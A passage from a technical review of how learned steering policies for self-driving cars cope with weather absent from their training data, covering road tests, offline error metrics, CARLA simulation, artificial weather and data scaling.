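The 80% speed setting may have made all of the Estonian policies look worse than they were. It is unlikely to explain the difference between autumn and snow, since the team used the same speed rule in both. Turning early might even have helped on snow, where a car can take longer to respond.

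### Low sun on a Finnish road

Maanpää and colleagues trained four networks on their 28 hours of recordings. One used only the camera, another used only the lidar, and a "dual" network processed the two inputs separately before combining their features.

The more elaborate "channel gated" dual network had an additional branch that took both inputs and produced 128 weights, 64 for the camera's features and 64 for the lidar's. Multiplying a feature by a small weight reduces its influence on the steering. If sunlight turned the camera image white, for example, this branch could in principle give the camera's features very small weights, so that the steering would depend on the lidar.

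The team measured offline error on 30 minutes of recordings held back from training. These contained 15 minutes on wet asphalt, 6 on asphalt covered with snow and slush, 5 on snow-covered gravel and 4 on gravel in autumn. They report one average for all four drives, so the error on snow alone is unknown.

The road tests took place in March 2020, in clear, sunny weather. The car drove on two test roads, 9.5 km of asphalt at 30 to 40 km/h and 4.1 km of single-lane gravel at 25 km/h. The asphalt road had a narrow lane, unclear markings, sharp bends and frost damage. In the table, the offline error is the root mean square error of the steering-wheel angle, and the percentages are the share of time that the policy steered.

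| Network | Offline error | Asphalt: policy steering | Asphalt: interventions | Gravel: policy steering | Gravel: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7.18° | 92.7% | 21 | 98.9% | 3 |
| Lidar | 7.33° | 95.1% | 14 | 100% | 0 |
| Dual | 6.75° | 94.4% | 15 | 100% | 0 |
| Channel gated dual | 6.00° | 93.3% | 20 | 100% | 0 |

Driving the 9.5 km of asphalt at 30 to 40 km/h takes 14 to 19 minutes, so the camera network's 21 interventions average one every 41 to 54 seconds. This is close to the estimated rate for the Estonian car on snow, although the Finnish car drove in clear weather. The two rates are not directly comparable because the roads and safety drivers differed. Still, a high intervention rate does not by itself show that the test weather is missing from the recordings.

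On the asphalt road, offline error poorly predicted which network would drive best. The channel gated network had the lowest error (6.00 degrees) but needed 20 interventions, while the lidar network had the highest error (7.33 degrees) and needed only 14. The offline differences between the gated network and the others are unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs, because when the team trained each network five times, its error on the test recordings typically varied by only about 0.1 degrees.

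Maanpää and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the low sun. Light reflected from the wet asphalt overexposed parts of the camera image, and direct sunlight caused lens flare. Unlike the lidar network, the gated network received these images, and its additional branch had apparently not learned to suppress them, because overexposed frames were rare in the training data. The offline test included 15 minutes of wet asphalt, but evidently not enough of this kind of light to reveal the weakness.

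The driving results are much less certain than the offline ones. Two equally good policies that need 34 interventions between them will differ by at least six about 40% of the time. The team estimates that inconsistent judgement by the safety driver causes an error of about one intervention, but random variation between runs is probably larger. The sun also moved between tests, so each network drove in different light. The results show that a lower offline error did not guarantee better driving, but they do not establish that the lidar network would come first again on another day.

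The results on the gravel road give some further support for the overexposure explanation. Only the camera network needed interventions there, and most of the three were due to overexposed images. But three is a small number, and the team notes that this road was easier because the car drove more slowly and the lane was wider relative to the car.

Low sun on wet asphalt was present but rare in the Finnish recordings. They included a large share of winter driving, but this did not prepare the camera network for a bright day in March. The team also tested the car in winter conditions, but published those drives as video without intervention counts, and some of them used earlier versions of the networks. The two studies therefore don't allow the most useful comparison, which is between driving on snow with and without snow in the training data. The Estonian team measured the case without it,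 but the Finnish team, which did train on snow, published no measurements of how well the car drove on it.

### Road tests of 2025 and 2026

No road test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of unseen weather. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) come closest in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained a camera network similar to PilotNet on 292,000 images from 150 drives. It then steered a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The training drives used the same street, so the network did not have to handle a new road.

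The policy completed all three runs in normal conditions and one of three on a wet road. It completed none of the nine runs with raindrops or mud on the windscreen or with sun glare. Two of the three glare runs ended after only 13% and 14% of the route, and the team classed all three as collisions. Another version of the network, trained further on artificially altered copies of the same images, completed all twelve runs in these difficult conditions.

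The original version completed 1 of 12 runs and the version with more varied training completed all 12, a difference too large to be luck. The team alternated the two versions during testing, so changes in the light or in the parked cars are unlikely to explain it. The difference is also good evidence that the original version's failures came mainly from the images rather than poor grip, because the other version drove the same car successfully on the same wet street. At 20 km/h, though, the car needed very little grip, so these runs provide little evidence about faster driving on ice.

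The paper does not list the weather during the 150 training drives. The original version's training data may have included some wet roads or low sun, in which case its failures were due to too few examples of those conditions rather than a complete lack of them. The team recorded the training data in autumn and tested in winter, but did not drive on snow. Because the street was the same, success there does not show that the retrained version could handle a different street in the rain.

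Lambertenghi and colleagues also added artificial weather to the live camera images while the original version was steering the real car. With artificial glare at the three highest strengths, the car turned too little and drifted outward after about half the route, which is consistent with its failures in real sun. But it completed the route with artificial raindrops at the highest strength, whereas it failed three times with real drops on the windscreen. The artificial tests used a shorter part of the street, which may explain some of the difference. The car also completed the route with one artificial snow effect at full strength, but with another, called "snowflakes", it steered too erratically to start the run except at the lowest strength. Because the artificial raindrops did not reproduce the failures seen with real ones, both snow results are weak evidence about real snow.

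Other recent road tests change something other than the weather, or do not let the policy steer. In *See Less, Drive Better* (2026), a policy trained in simulation steered a full-size car along a park road in spring and through a dim underground garage with no clear lanes. The garage was unlike anything in the policy's training, but it tested unfamiliar light and surroundings rather than weather. The paper describes successful drives without giving intervention counts.

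*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) included tests in real snow. Researchers drove a van along a route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, on two days in February and March 2026, in dry and snowy conditions, while a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of it. They had not trained their model on recordings from these drives. Because a person drove the van and the model only chose between braking and driving on, the test does not show whether the model could have kept the van in its lane.

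Companies test on a much larger scale but publish less about the conditions. Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without adjusting its system to each city beforehand, according to its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Some of those drives probably took place in bad weather. But Wayve's training data comes from more than 70 countries and may already cover the weather in a new city, so the number of cities does not show how often the system was tested in unfamiliar weather.

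Waymo's *creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes years of regular driving in some of the snowiest parts of the United States as preparation for operating there. This is a sensible way to develop a car that has to drive in snow, but driving the finished system in snow will not test how it handles unrecorded weather.

Niemelä (2026), in *Suomi liikkuu kohti itseohjautuvia autoja*, reported in November that Tesla was receiving permission to sell cars with its assisted-driving system in Finland, and named winter conditions as a challenge for the system. Sales there could lead to more winter driving with the system, and interventions by Finnish customers would show where it has trouble. To find out whether missing recordings were the cause, researchers would also need to know how much driving in snow Tesla had trained it on.

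A more direct test would compare two policies on the same snowy road. Engineers would train both on the same number of hours of recordings, but only one policy's recordings would include snow. The policies would take turns steering the same car, with the same tyres and sensor positions, so grip would affect both equally. The safety driver would not know which policy was active, and so could not take over sooner from the one they expected to fail.

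If the difference were as large as the one between autumn and snow in Estonia, a few return trips on the 4.3 km track would probably be enough to detect it. A smaller difference would take much more driving. Suppose the policy trained with snow averaged 3.6 km per intervention, like the Estonian lidar policies in autumn, and the other needed twice as many interventions. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each policy would need to drive about 90 km, or roughly ten return trips. The team would also need to spread those trips over several snowfalls.

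## What held-out recordings and simulators predict

A road test in snow requires snowfall, a prepared car, a safety driver and many kilometres of driving. Engineers therefore do most of their testing by measuring offline error on recordings held back from training or by letting the policy drive in a simulator. Both methods can expose a weak policy without a road test, but a good result is informative only if the test differs from the training data in the same way the real weather will.

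### Random frames, separate journeys and withheld weather

The easiest way to hold back data is to pick frames at random. Suppose engineers set aside 10% of the frames from recordings made at ten frames per second. The chance that both neighbours of a held-out frame are also held out is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the network has trained on an image from a tenth of a second earlier or later, when the view and the driver's steering were almost the same. A network can therefore get a low error on this test by memorising the drives, so a low error is almost no evidence of how it will steer on a new road, let alone in new weather. A high error would still mean that something is wrong with the network or its training.

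Holding back whole journeys removes these neighbours, if no part of a test journey is also in the training set. Tampuu and colleagues trained one lidar policy with two extra recordings from their test track, then measured its offline error on sections of the same two recordings. The error was 4.0 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees for the three lidar policies that had not trained on them. They also trained a camera policy with the two extra recordings, but measured its error on new recordings made the following May. Its error was 6.0 degrees, compared with 6.3 to 6.7 for the other camera policies, a much smaller advantage.

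Separate journeys can still share a road, a day and a snowfall. The two Estonian winter recordings started 22 minutes apart, so training a policy on one and testing it on the other would show how it steers in the same snowfall it was trained on. To estimate its error in a different snowfall, engineers have to keep all recordings from the same day together, in either the training set or the test set.

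To find out how a policy performs when a kind of weather is missing from its training data, researchers have to withhold all recordings of that weather. They could train policy A without snow and policy B with it, using the same total hours, and test both on snowy recordings from days that neither has seen. If A has a much larger error than B, the missing snow is responsible. If both have large errors, the road may be hard to see in snow whatever the training. Researchers also must not use the withheld snowy recordings to decide when to stop training or which network to keep, since this would favour a policy that happens to do well in snow.

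Engineers can only run this test with weather they have recorded. A team with no recordings of snow could withhold its rain recordings from training, then its fog recordings, to learn how well its training method works when a kind of weather is missing. But the team couldn't safely assume that either result holds for snow, where drivers take a different line and the car responds differently.

The choice of held-out recordings can greatly change a network's measured error. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained steering networks in the CARLA simulator. One network had a mean squared error of 0.0007 on new recordings from the town and weather of its training data, and 0.0166, about 24 times as much, on recordings from a new town with new weather. Its success rate in driving to a destination fell from 76% to 4%. Because the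 town and the weather changed together, these figures don't show how much of the decline was due to weather.

### Offline error and driving success in the 2018 study

The 2018 study mainly tested whether a network's offline error predicts how well it drives. The team trained 45 networks, varying the amount of data, the depth and the training procedure, and tested each at up to eleven stages of training. The networks controlled only the steering, while the program that had supplied the demonstrations controlled the accelerator and brake.

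The team measured the relationship with the Pearson correlation, which is 0 if two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 if they lie exactly on a straight line. In the new town and weather, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate had a size of only 0.39, so a straight-line relationship would account for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). The team left out the half of the networks with the worst offline scores, which probably lowered the correlation, because very bad networks are easy to tell from good ones.

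Improving the recordings raised the correlation more than improving the formulas did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the team added noise to the demonstrator's steering so that the recordings included recoveries. It was 0.77 with images from two side cameras as well as the central one. These results fit the theory of compounding errors.

For engineers with only a central camera and no added noise, the study tried other measures of error. Absolute error reached 0.61. Another measure, thresholded relative error, reached 0.64. It is the share of frames in which

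|π(o) − a| > α × |a|

where a is the demonstrator's steering angle. With α = 0.1, an error of 1 degree counts when the demonstrator steered by 5 degrees but not when the angle was 20 degrees. In twelve comparisons between versions of a network, the version with the lowest relative error was also the best driver ten times. For squared error it was six times. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over several frames, did not improve on plain absolute error.

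Average offline accuracy can be misleading. Two networks had similar offline accuracy, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large but brief error in a bend, which hardly affected its average accuracy.

The exact correlations are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and drove in two simple simulated towns. The validation recordings also came from the same conditions as each driving test, so the study shows how well offline error predicts driving when engineers already have recordings from the test weather. It did not test whether error on recordings from one kind of weather predicts driving in another.

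### Seventeen road tests in Estonia

Tampuu and colleagues made the same comparison with a real car. They took 17 test drives by eight policies, four with a camera and four with lidar, and compared the distance per intervention with two offline measures. One was the mean absolute steering error. The other was the smoothness of the policy's commands, which they call whiteness:

W = √( average of (ΔP / Δt)² )

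ΔP is the change in the policy's steering output from one frame to the next, and Δt is the time between the two frames. If the output changes by 2 degrees every tenth of a second, W is 20 degrees per second. The team had noticed during the drives that jerky steering often came just before an intervention.

Policies with larger steering errors or jerkier commands, measured as whiteness, tended to drive less far between interventions. The correlation with distance per intervention was −0.76 for steering error and −0.72 for whiteness, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the two measures together gave a correlation of −0.82, which was not a significant improvement on steering error alone.

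Much of the strength of these correlations comes from faults in the tests. In four of the 17 drives the camera image had red and blue swapped, and in four others the lidar had moved. All eight had offline errors above 6.8 degrees and averaged less than 1.2 km per intervention. The nine drives with correct input all had smaller errors, and they went further between interventions.

It is much less clear whether offline error can rank policies that are working properly. Without the eight faulty drives and the lidar policy tested on its own training recordings, the published values for the remaining eight drives give a correlation of about −0.42. With so few drives, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.87 to +0.40, so the data are consistent with no relationship. Chance on the road adds uncertainty. One lidar policy appears twice with the same offline error, once at 4.2 km per intervention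 and once with no interventions, which the team entered as 10 km.

Whiteness also depends on frame rate. The lidar supplied ten frames per second and the camera about thirty, so a jitter of 2 degrees between frames gives 20 degrees per second for a lidar policy but about 60 for a camera policy. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the choice of sensor.

However, whiteness has an advantage for rare weather because it doesn't require a record of what the driver did. Engineers could calculate it on snowy images that have no steering data, as long as the camera and its position match those in the training recordings. A high value would suggest that the policy reacts differently to nearly identical images. A low value is much weaker evidence of good driving, because a policy with constant output would be perfectly smooth, as Tampuu and colleagues point out, but would drive off the road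 at the first bend.

The Estonian analysis does not show that summer recordings can predict winter driving. The team assumed that an error measured in summer would contain no information about driving in winter, so for each drive they calculated the offline measures on human driving from the same track, in a similar season and with the same sensor arrangement. They also recorded a human driving the track in January for this purpose, but none of the 17 drives was on snow or at night.

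Moving the lidar showed how much it matters that recordings match the test conditions. On the autumn recordings, the three main lidar policies had errors of about 6 degrees, which did not predict what would happen in May. On recordings made in May with the lidar in its new position, covering only 4.3 km in each direction, their errors were 7.5 to 9.6 degrees. A team could take the same precaution in snow by having a person drive the route first and calculating the policy's error on that recording before letting it steer. A sharp rise in error would be a good reason to cancel the test, but a small error would not show that the policy is safe. In the Finnish road tests, the network with the lowest offline error needed almost the most interventions.

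### Giving more weight to uncertain frames

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) returned to the question with larger networks and harder routes. The researchers tested 82 versions of a policy in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, with both routes and weather absent from the training data. The versions differed in network, sensors and length of training. In some, they also switched off 10% to 30% of the network's units at random during driving to get a wider range of quality.

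Their main measure of driving was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions, then averages the results over all routes. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. A measure from the 2018 study that only checks whether the policy steers left, right or straight on had a correlation of 0.65 in that study but 0.22 in this one. An offline measure can therefore work well in one set of tests and poorly in another.

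The new measure gives more weight to frames in which the policy is uncertain. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same frame through the network several times, with different units switched off at random.
2. Calculate the variance u of the outputs. A large variance means that the output depends heavily on which units are active.
3. Multiply the error on that frame by u^γ, where γ sets how much the uncertainty matters, and average over all frames.

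When γ is 1, a frame with a variance of 0.4 counts four times as much as a frame with the same error and a variance of 0.1. The final measure is a weighted sum of several errors adjusted this way. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Replacing the random switching with several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80.

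Aich and colleagues also took the uncertainty weights from a single network and used them for all the others. The correlation was then 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. This suggests that the method works largely by identifying frames that are difficult for many networks, rather than by measuring each policy's own uncertainty.

The improvement from 0.61 to 0.69 is useful but modest, and some of the 82 versions were deliberately damaged, which makes good and bad policies easier to tell apart. In trials with a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, unweighted error in steering and speed had a higher correlation with the driving score than weighted error did. The study gives no separate results for each kind of weather. A team using the measure for snow would still need snowy recordings, because the measure can only weight frames that are in the test set.

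### New weather and new towns in CARLA

A simulator allows closed-loop tests, which avoid the main weakness of offline error, and lets engineers change the weather while keeping the road the same. In *CIRL* (2018), Liang, Wang and colleagues trained a policy to copy 14 hours of recorded driving, then improved it by reinforcement learning in CARLA. They compared it with earlier systems under four conditions. Codevilla and colleagues ran the same benchmark in 2019 with their speed-predicting network. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each system reached its destination on routes with several turns and no other traffic.

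| System | Known town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed pipeline | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |
| Behaviour cloning | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| CIRL | 93 | 86 | 53 | 68 |
| Speed-predicting network | 95 | 96 | 69 | 92 |

New weather alone changed the success rate by between −7 and +14 percentage points. A new town alone reduced it by 26 to 56 points. There are several reasons why learned policies seem to cope easily with unfamiliar weather here, even though the Estonian car had trouble in snow.

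The test weather was mild, and probably easier than some of the training weather. In the new town, all four systems did better in new weather than in familiar weather, and the hand-designed pipeline did so in the familiar town too. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain these results. The familiar weather included heavy rain at noon, while the new weather in the 2019 study was soft rain at sunset and sunset after rain. The familiar weather may have had sharper shadows or denser rain, though neither study tested this.

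The policies had also trained on weather very similar to the test weather. Their recordings contained rain at midday and a clear sky at sunset, so soft rain at sunset was a new combination of familiar conditions. A stricter test would be to train a policy only in clear weather at noon and then test it in rain. This is possible in CARLA, where users can set the rain, clouds and height of the sun separately.

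Even a new combination can be difficult if it is severe enough. Liang and colleagues tested their policy in a second set of four new weathers and report an average success rate of 87% in the familiar town. This average hides a weak result in hard rain at sunset, where the success rate was only 56%, compared with 92% to 96% in the other three weathers. In the new town, the success rate in hard rain at sunset was 5%. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results in rain mainly to how hard it was to see the road.

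A third reason is that the roads are familiar. In the "new weather" condition, the car drives through the same town as in the training recordings. The town has 2.9 km of road, and the 2019 network trained on ten hours of driving. Even at an average of 15 km/h, that is 150 km, or about 50 times the length of the town's roads. A network with so many views of each bend can use a particular building or wall to decide when to turn, and these landmarks stay in place when the weather changes. The large drop in the new town, even in familiar weather, suggests that the policies did rely on such details. The last column of the table is therefore more relevant to a car that meets snow on a road it has never driven.

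The fourth reason is that weather in CARLA has no effect on physics and is visible only to the camera sensors, according to *1st. World and client*, a page of the simulator's documentation. The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing simulated test scenes, repeats CARLA's descriptions of the settings. Clouds, rain and puddles affect only the colour camera, and wind moves clouds, raindrops and plants but not the car. A lidar policy would therefore receive the same data in a simulated downpour as on a dry day, so a perfect score in simulated rain would not show that it can drive in real rain.

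The weather settings listed in CARLA's documentation include rain, puddles, wetness, fog, dust and the position of the sun, but not snow or friction. The documentation describes later versions than 0.8.4, which the 2019 experiments used, but the older version is unlikely to have been more realistic in this respect. Neither study included snowy weather.

CARLA sets tyre friction separately from the weather, so an engineer who selects heavy rain and changes nothing else is testing a car with the grip of a dry road on one that looks wet. CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019) introduced the option to change friction and other wheel properties while the simulator is running. According to CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics*, the values return to their defaults when the run ends, so a test script has to set them each time.

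The unchanged grip probably had little influence on the scores in the table, because real tyres also have enough grip for gentle town driving in soft rain. It matters much more when using the scores to predict driving on snow. The demonstrator in the 2019 study drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, plausible for packed snow, the tightest curve a car can follow at 15 km/h has a radius of v²/(μg), or about 9 metres. With a coefficient of 0.8, the radius is just over 2 metres. A turn at a street corner could therefore be near the limit of grip on snow, even at low speed.

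The demonstrator also aimed for the lane centre at these fixed speeds, whatever the weather. CARLA's weather changes p(x), the images, but not the driver's behaviour or the car's response. If a policy fails even under these favourable conditions, the problem is in how it processes the images, unless the simulated rain looks like nothing a real camera would record. Passing the test shows only that the policy can handle this change in the images on these roads.

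Simulated images also differ from real ones in any weather. Liang and colleagues applied their CARLA policy directly to real recordings from comma.ai, and its mean steering error was 2.94, compared with 1.21 for PilotNet. After further training on the real recordings, the CARLA policy's error fell to 1.17, but the same network trained only on those recordings did almost as well, at 1.19. Good steering in simulated rain is therefore weak evidence of good steering in real rain until engineers have compared the two for the same policy.

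### Artificial weather on recorded images

Another method keeps real recordings and changes their weather. Engineers take an image x, add rain or fog with a transformation T, and check whether the policy still steers in much the same way:

|π(T(x)) − π(x)| ≤ τ

τ is the largest change that they accept. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody knows the exact right answer but everyone agrees that two answers should match. Here it means that the test does not need a human steering angle for the new weather.

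DeepTest and DeepRoad, two early examples from 2018, applied this idea to steering networks. DeepTest used ordinary image processing, such as blurring, changing the brightness and adding fog or rain. DeepRoad turned sunny scenes into snowy or rainy ones with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. More recent methods use diffusion models, which build an image out of noise in many small steps. A text description can specify the weather, while an outline of the original scene keeps the road in place.

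The formula assumes that the correct steering stays the same, even with better images. This is reasonable for light fog but can be wrong for snow with wheel tracks. In the earlier example, tracks 30 cm from the lane centre changed the steering by about 9 degrees. If τ is 5 degrees, a policy that correctly followed the tracks would fail the test, and one that ignored them would pass. A diffusion model may also generate tracks that lead somewhere no driver would go.

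A failure can also come from the image transformation, because generated images may contain odd textures or slightly shifted edges. This is a serious possibility, since the Estonian policies reacted to a shift of a single pixel. Engineers can check by having the generator reproduce the scene in its original weather. If the policy's steering still changes, the weather is not the cause.

If the control test goes well and the correct steering is unchanged, a failure is good evidence that the policy depends on some detail that the weather alters. It does not show that the car would leave its lane, because a brief error may do no harm. A pass is weaker evidence, because the policy may have been wrong in both images, or the artificial weather may lack whatever causes errors in reality, as the artificial raindrops apparently did in the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

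### Rain, snow and fog added to nuScenes

Researchers now run similar tests on path planners. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, describe a planner that generates several possible paths with a diffusion model and uses reinforcement learning to favour safe and varied ones. They tested it on the snow, rain and fog conditions in nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes validation set with 27 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths.

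The table shows the collision rate for four planners, which is the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user within the next three seconds. The rates for clean images come from a separate comparison in the same paper, so the increases are approximate.

| Planner | Clean images | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
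| MomAD | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| DIVER | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

DIVER has the lowest collision rate in every column. In artificial snow, about one in 400 of its planned paths would hit something, compared with one in 200 for SparseDrive, the planner this version of DIVER is built on. But DIVER's rate rises by at least about two thirds in each kind of weather, while MomAD's rises by less than half. A planner can have a low rate in bad weather because it is good in all weather or because the weather hardly affects it, so engineers need to compare that rate with its rate in clear weather.

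The increases show that artificial weather is enough to make all four planners choose worse paths. They do not measure how often a car would collide, because the planners never drove and the other road users followed their recorded movements.

The collision rate is also the wrong measure for lane keeping. A path that leaves an empty road and ends in a ditch counts as safe because it hits no other road user. Distance from the human driver's path would detect this, although Song and colleagues reject that measure for their purpose because a different path can also be safe. On a narrow snowy road with one pair of wheel tracks, there are far fewer safe alternatives, so distance from the driver's path would be more informative. Measuring it would require recordings of people driving on real snow. nuScenes has none, and artificial snow leaves the driver's original path unchanged.

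A planner can even pass such a test without using camera images. Aich and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple model with no camera input got competitive offline scores. Such a model might use the car's current speed and direction, which often predict its path over the next three seconds quite well. Adding fog to the images would not change the model's output, so it would appear perfectly robust. Engineers can check for this by replacing the images with blank ones. If the score hardly changes, the test is weak evidence of how the planner copes with weather.

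## Ways to widen the weather a policy learns from

If tests show that a policy steers badly in snow or low sun, engineers can record more driving, use their existing recordings differently, or produce training images without driving. New recordings show real weather and what a driver did in it, but recordings of bad weather accumulate slowly. Repainted and simulated images can show any weather immediately, but engineers have to supply the correct steering themselves.

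### More hours in the same proportions

Companies with large fleets have measured how much a policy improves as its training set grows. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one network design on collections of 10,000 to 4 million short recordings, the largest of which came to about 30,000 hours. Their offline error was the average distance between the planned path and the driver's path, and it followed a power law:

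error = constant × N^(−0.188)

Each doubling of the number of recordings reduces the error by about 12%, and going from 10,000 to 4 million reduces it by about two thirds. Closed-loop scores, from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, did not follow this pattern. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, examined lane keeping separately. The NVIDIA team, which included Bojarski and Muller from the PilotNet project, trained on ten collections from 16 to 8,192 hours. For lane keeping, the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead fitted the formula

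error = 0.546 + 1.42 × h^(−0.413)

where h is the number of hours and the error is scaled to be about 1 at 16 hours. At 8,192 hours the second term is only 0.034 and the total is 0.580. According to the fit, even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the error by only another 6%. However, part of this limit comes from the network. When the team roughly doubled the size of the part that processes images, the policy reached the same lane-keeping error with 2,970 hours.

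In closed loop, the gains stopped much earlier. On two simulated highway routes with little traffic, the distance before the car left the drivable area grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km. According to the formula, the offline error fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to situations that the policy steers itself into, which rarely appear in additional recordings of competent driving. PilotNet, which trained on shifted and rotated views, averaged about 500 km between interventions on real highways. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that a shortage of driving hours was not the main problem.

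In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The number of failed closed-loop simulator runs fell roughly as a power law as they used more computation for training. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so drifting out of an empty lane did not necessarily count. The network received the road layout as map lines and other road users as boxes, instead of camera images. The result is weak evidence about unfamiliar weather because the network never had to find a road under snow.

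None of the three studies varied weather separately. Zheng and colleagues recorded in various kinds of weather but sorted their data into 23 types by traffic and manoeuvre. In Naumann and colleagues' data, the road was dry 70% of the time, wet 25% and snowy or icy 5%, and they kept this mix similar at every dataset size. Their largest dataset therefore has about 410 hours on snow or ice, nearly 15 times the length of the whole Finnish set. They could measure how lane keeping on snow improves with more data by calculating the error of their ten networks on the snowy test recordings alone.

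One of Zheng and colleagues' experiments is relevant to combinations of conditions that the recordings lack. They removed two scenario types from the training data, including one in which the car moves around an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 recordings, the network's error was larger in these scenarios than in similar ones that it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed, and the error in the highway scenario fell below that in some scenarios that it had trained on. The network had apparently combined driving at high speed with avoiding obstacles at low speed. A policy might similarly handle snow at night after training on snow by day and on dry roads at night. Combining conditions in this way can't help a policy that has never trained on snow.

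A network can also learn more from each recording if it has more to predict. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained driving models to predict future camera images as well as the driver's actions. An image provides thousands of pixels to learn from, compared with the few numbers in an action. In experiments with up to 70 million frames, models trained with this extra task improved more with additional data. Predicting images might also help a network learn what rain and snow look like, but only if they appear in the recordings.

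### Wider demonstrations in CARLA

Engineers can also plan which driving to record. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes a project that widened its demonstrations in three stages. It began with about seven minutes of manual driving. The resulting policy followed the road, but Kieto recalls that about one run in ten ended in a collision. The second stage added hours of more varied driving. For the third, Kieto wrote a program that works through the map systematically:

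1. It lists every starting point and finds which turns are possible at the next junction.
2. It places the car up to 25 cm to the side of its normal position and up to 3 degrees off its heading.
3. CARLA's autopilot drives for 30 seconds.
4. The program checks which turn the car actually made, and keeps the recording only if it still needs examples of that turn.

The final policy trained on 448 of these recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving. In Kieto's runs it drove for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and it also drove in a town that was not in its training data. There was no other traffic, and Kieto watched these runs but did not log them as a benchmark. The policy also received a line of points along the lane centre, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, which makes lane keeping much easier than with a camera alone.

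The amount of data and its variety grew together in Kieto's project, so the results do not show the separate effect of each. Kieto proposes training on subsets of different lengths to measure the effect of more data. Kieto's program balanced the number of left turns, right turns and straight runs, but 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching or leaving the junction. The weather never changed, but the same program could collect recordings for each combination of conditions, with friction set to match the road surface. It would then need to count frames as well as recordings.

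### Giving rare weather more influence

With a fixed set of recordings, engineers can resample, which means showing the network some frames more often than others. To raise a kind of weather to a chosen share of training, they multiply its frequency by

weight = target share / recorded share

If snow makes up 1% of the frames and the target is 20%, the network trains on each snowy frame 20 times as often. This can change which cues it learns. In the earlier example of a snowbank that shifts the apparent road edge by 40 cm, relying on that edge added at most 4% to the average squared error when 1% of frames were snowy. At 20%, it adds as much as 80%, so training pushes the network much more strongly towards using the lane markings.

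Resampling repeats existing frames, so it does not add any new snowstorms. If all the snowy frames come from one afternoon, the network may memorise that afternoon's road and light. If there are no snowy frames, resampling cannot help the network learn to drive in snow.

Adding new recordings of a rare situation is more effective. Zheng and colleagues added recordings of two scenario types in which their network did poorly, while keeping the total at 2 million. Offline error fell by 17% for one type when its recordings went from 643 to 1,485, and by 33% for the other when they went from 4,972 to 21,836. According to the team's general power law, a 17% reduction would take about 2.7 times as much data of every kind, or over 3 million more recordings instead of 842. The law describes the average over all scenarios and may not hold for this one, but the difference is very large. The scenarios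 were kinds of lane change and merging, not weather, and the team did not report whether the network got worse in other scenarios as a result.

Driver takeovers are another source of targeted recordings. A car can save the seconds around each takeover, and engineers can then train a policy on what the driver did after taking control. On snow in Estonia, the lidar policies needed 75 interventions in 23.8 km. Five seconds from each would yield 3,750 frames at ten frames per second, all from places where a policy had trouble. Many of these frames would show the car returning to its path.

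The driver's actions label only the frames after the takeover. The commands recorded in the seconds before it are the policy's own mistakes, so engineers have to discard them or ask someone to supply the right steering, as in DAgger. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to steering, such as nervousness in fog. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much takeover recordings, or resampling by weather, improve lane keeping in rare conditions.

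### Transferring labels from one weather to fourteen others

Images of bad weather are much easier to find than images paired with a driver's steering. Khan, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generalizing Sensorimotor Control Across Weather Conditions*, therefore tried to reuse steering labels from good weather. They collected 6,500 images in one of CARLA's 15 preset weathers, of which 3,200 had steering labels, and aimed to cover the other 14. Their procedure has four steps:

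1. Train a "teacher" network on the 3,200 labelled images.
2. Repaint the images in other weathers with image-translation networks. Such networks learn from separate collections of images in each weather, which do not have to show the same places.
3. Give each repainted image the steering angle of the original. If the original has no label, use the teacher's output for it instead.
4. Train a "student" network on the original and repainted images together.

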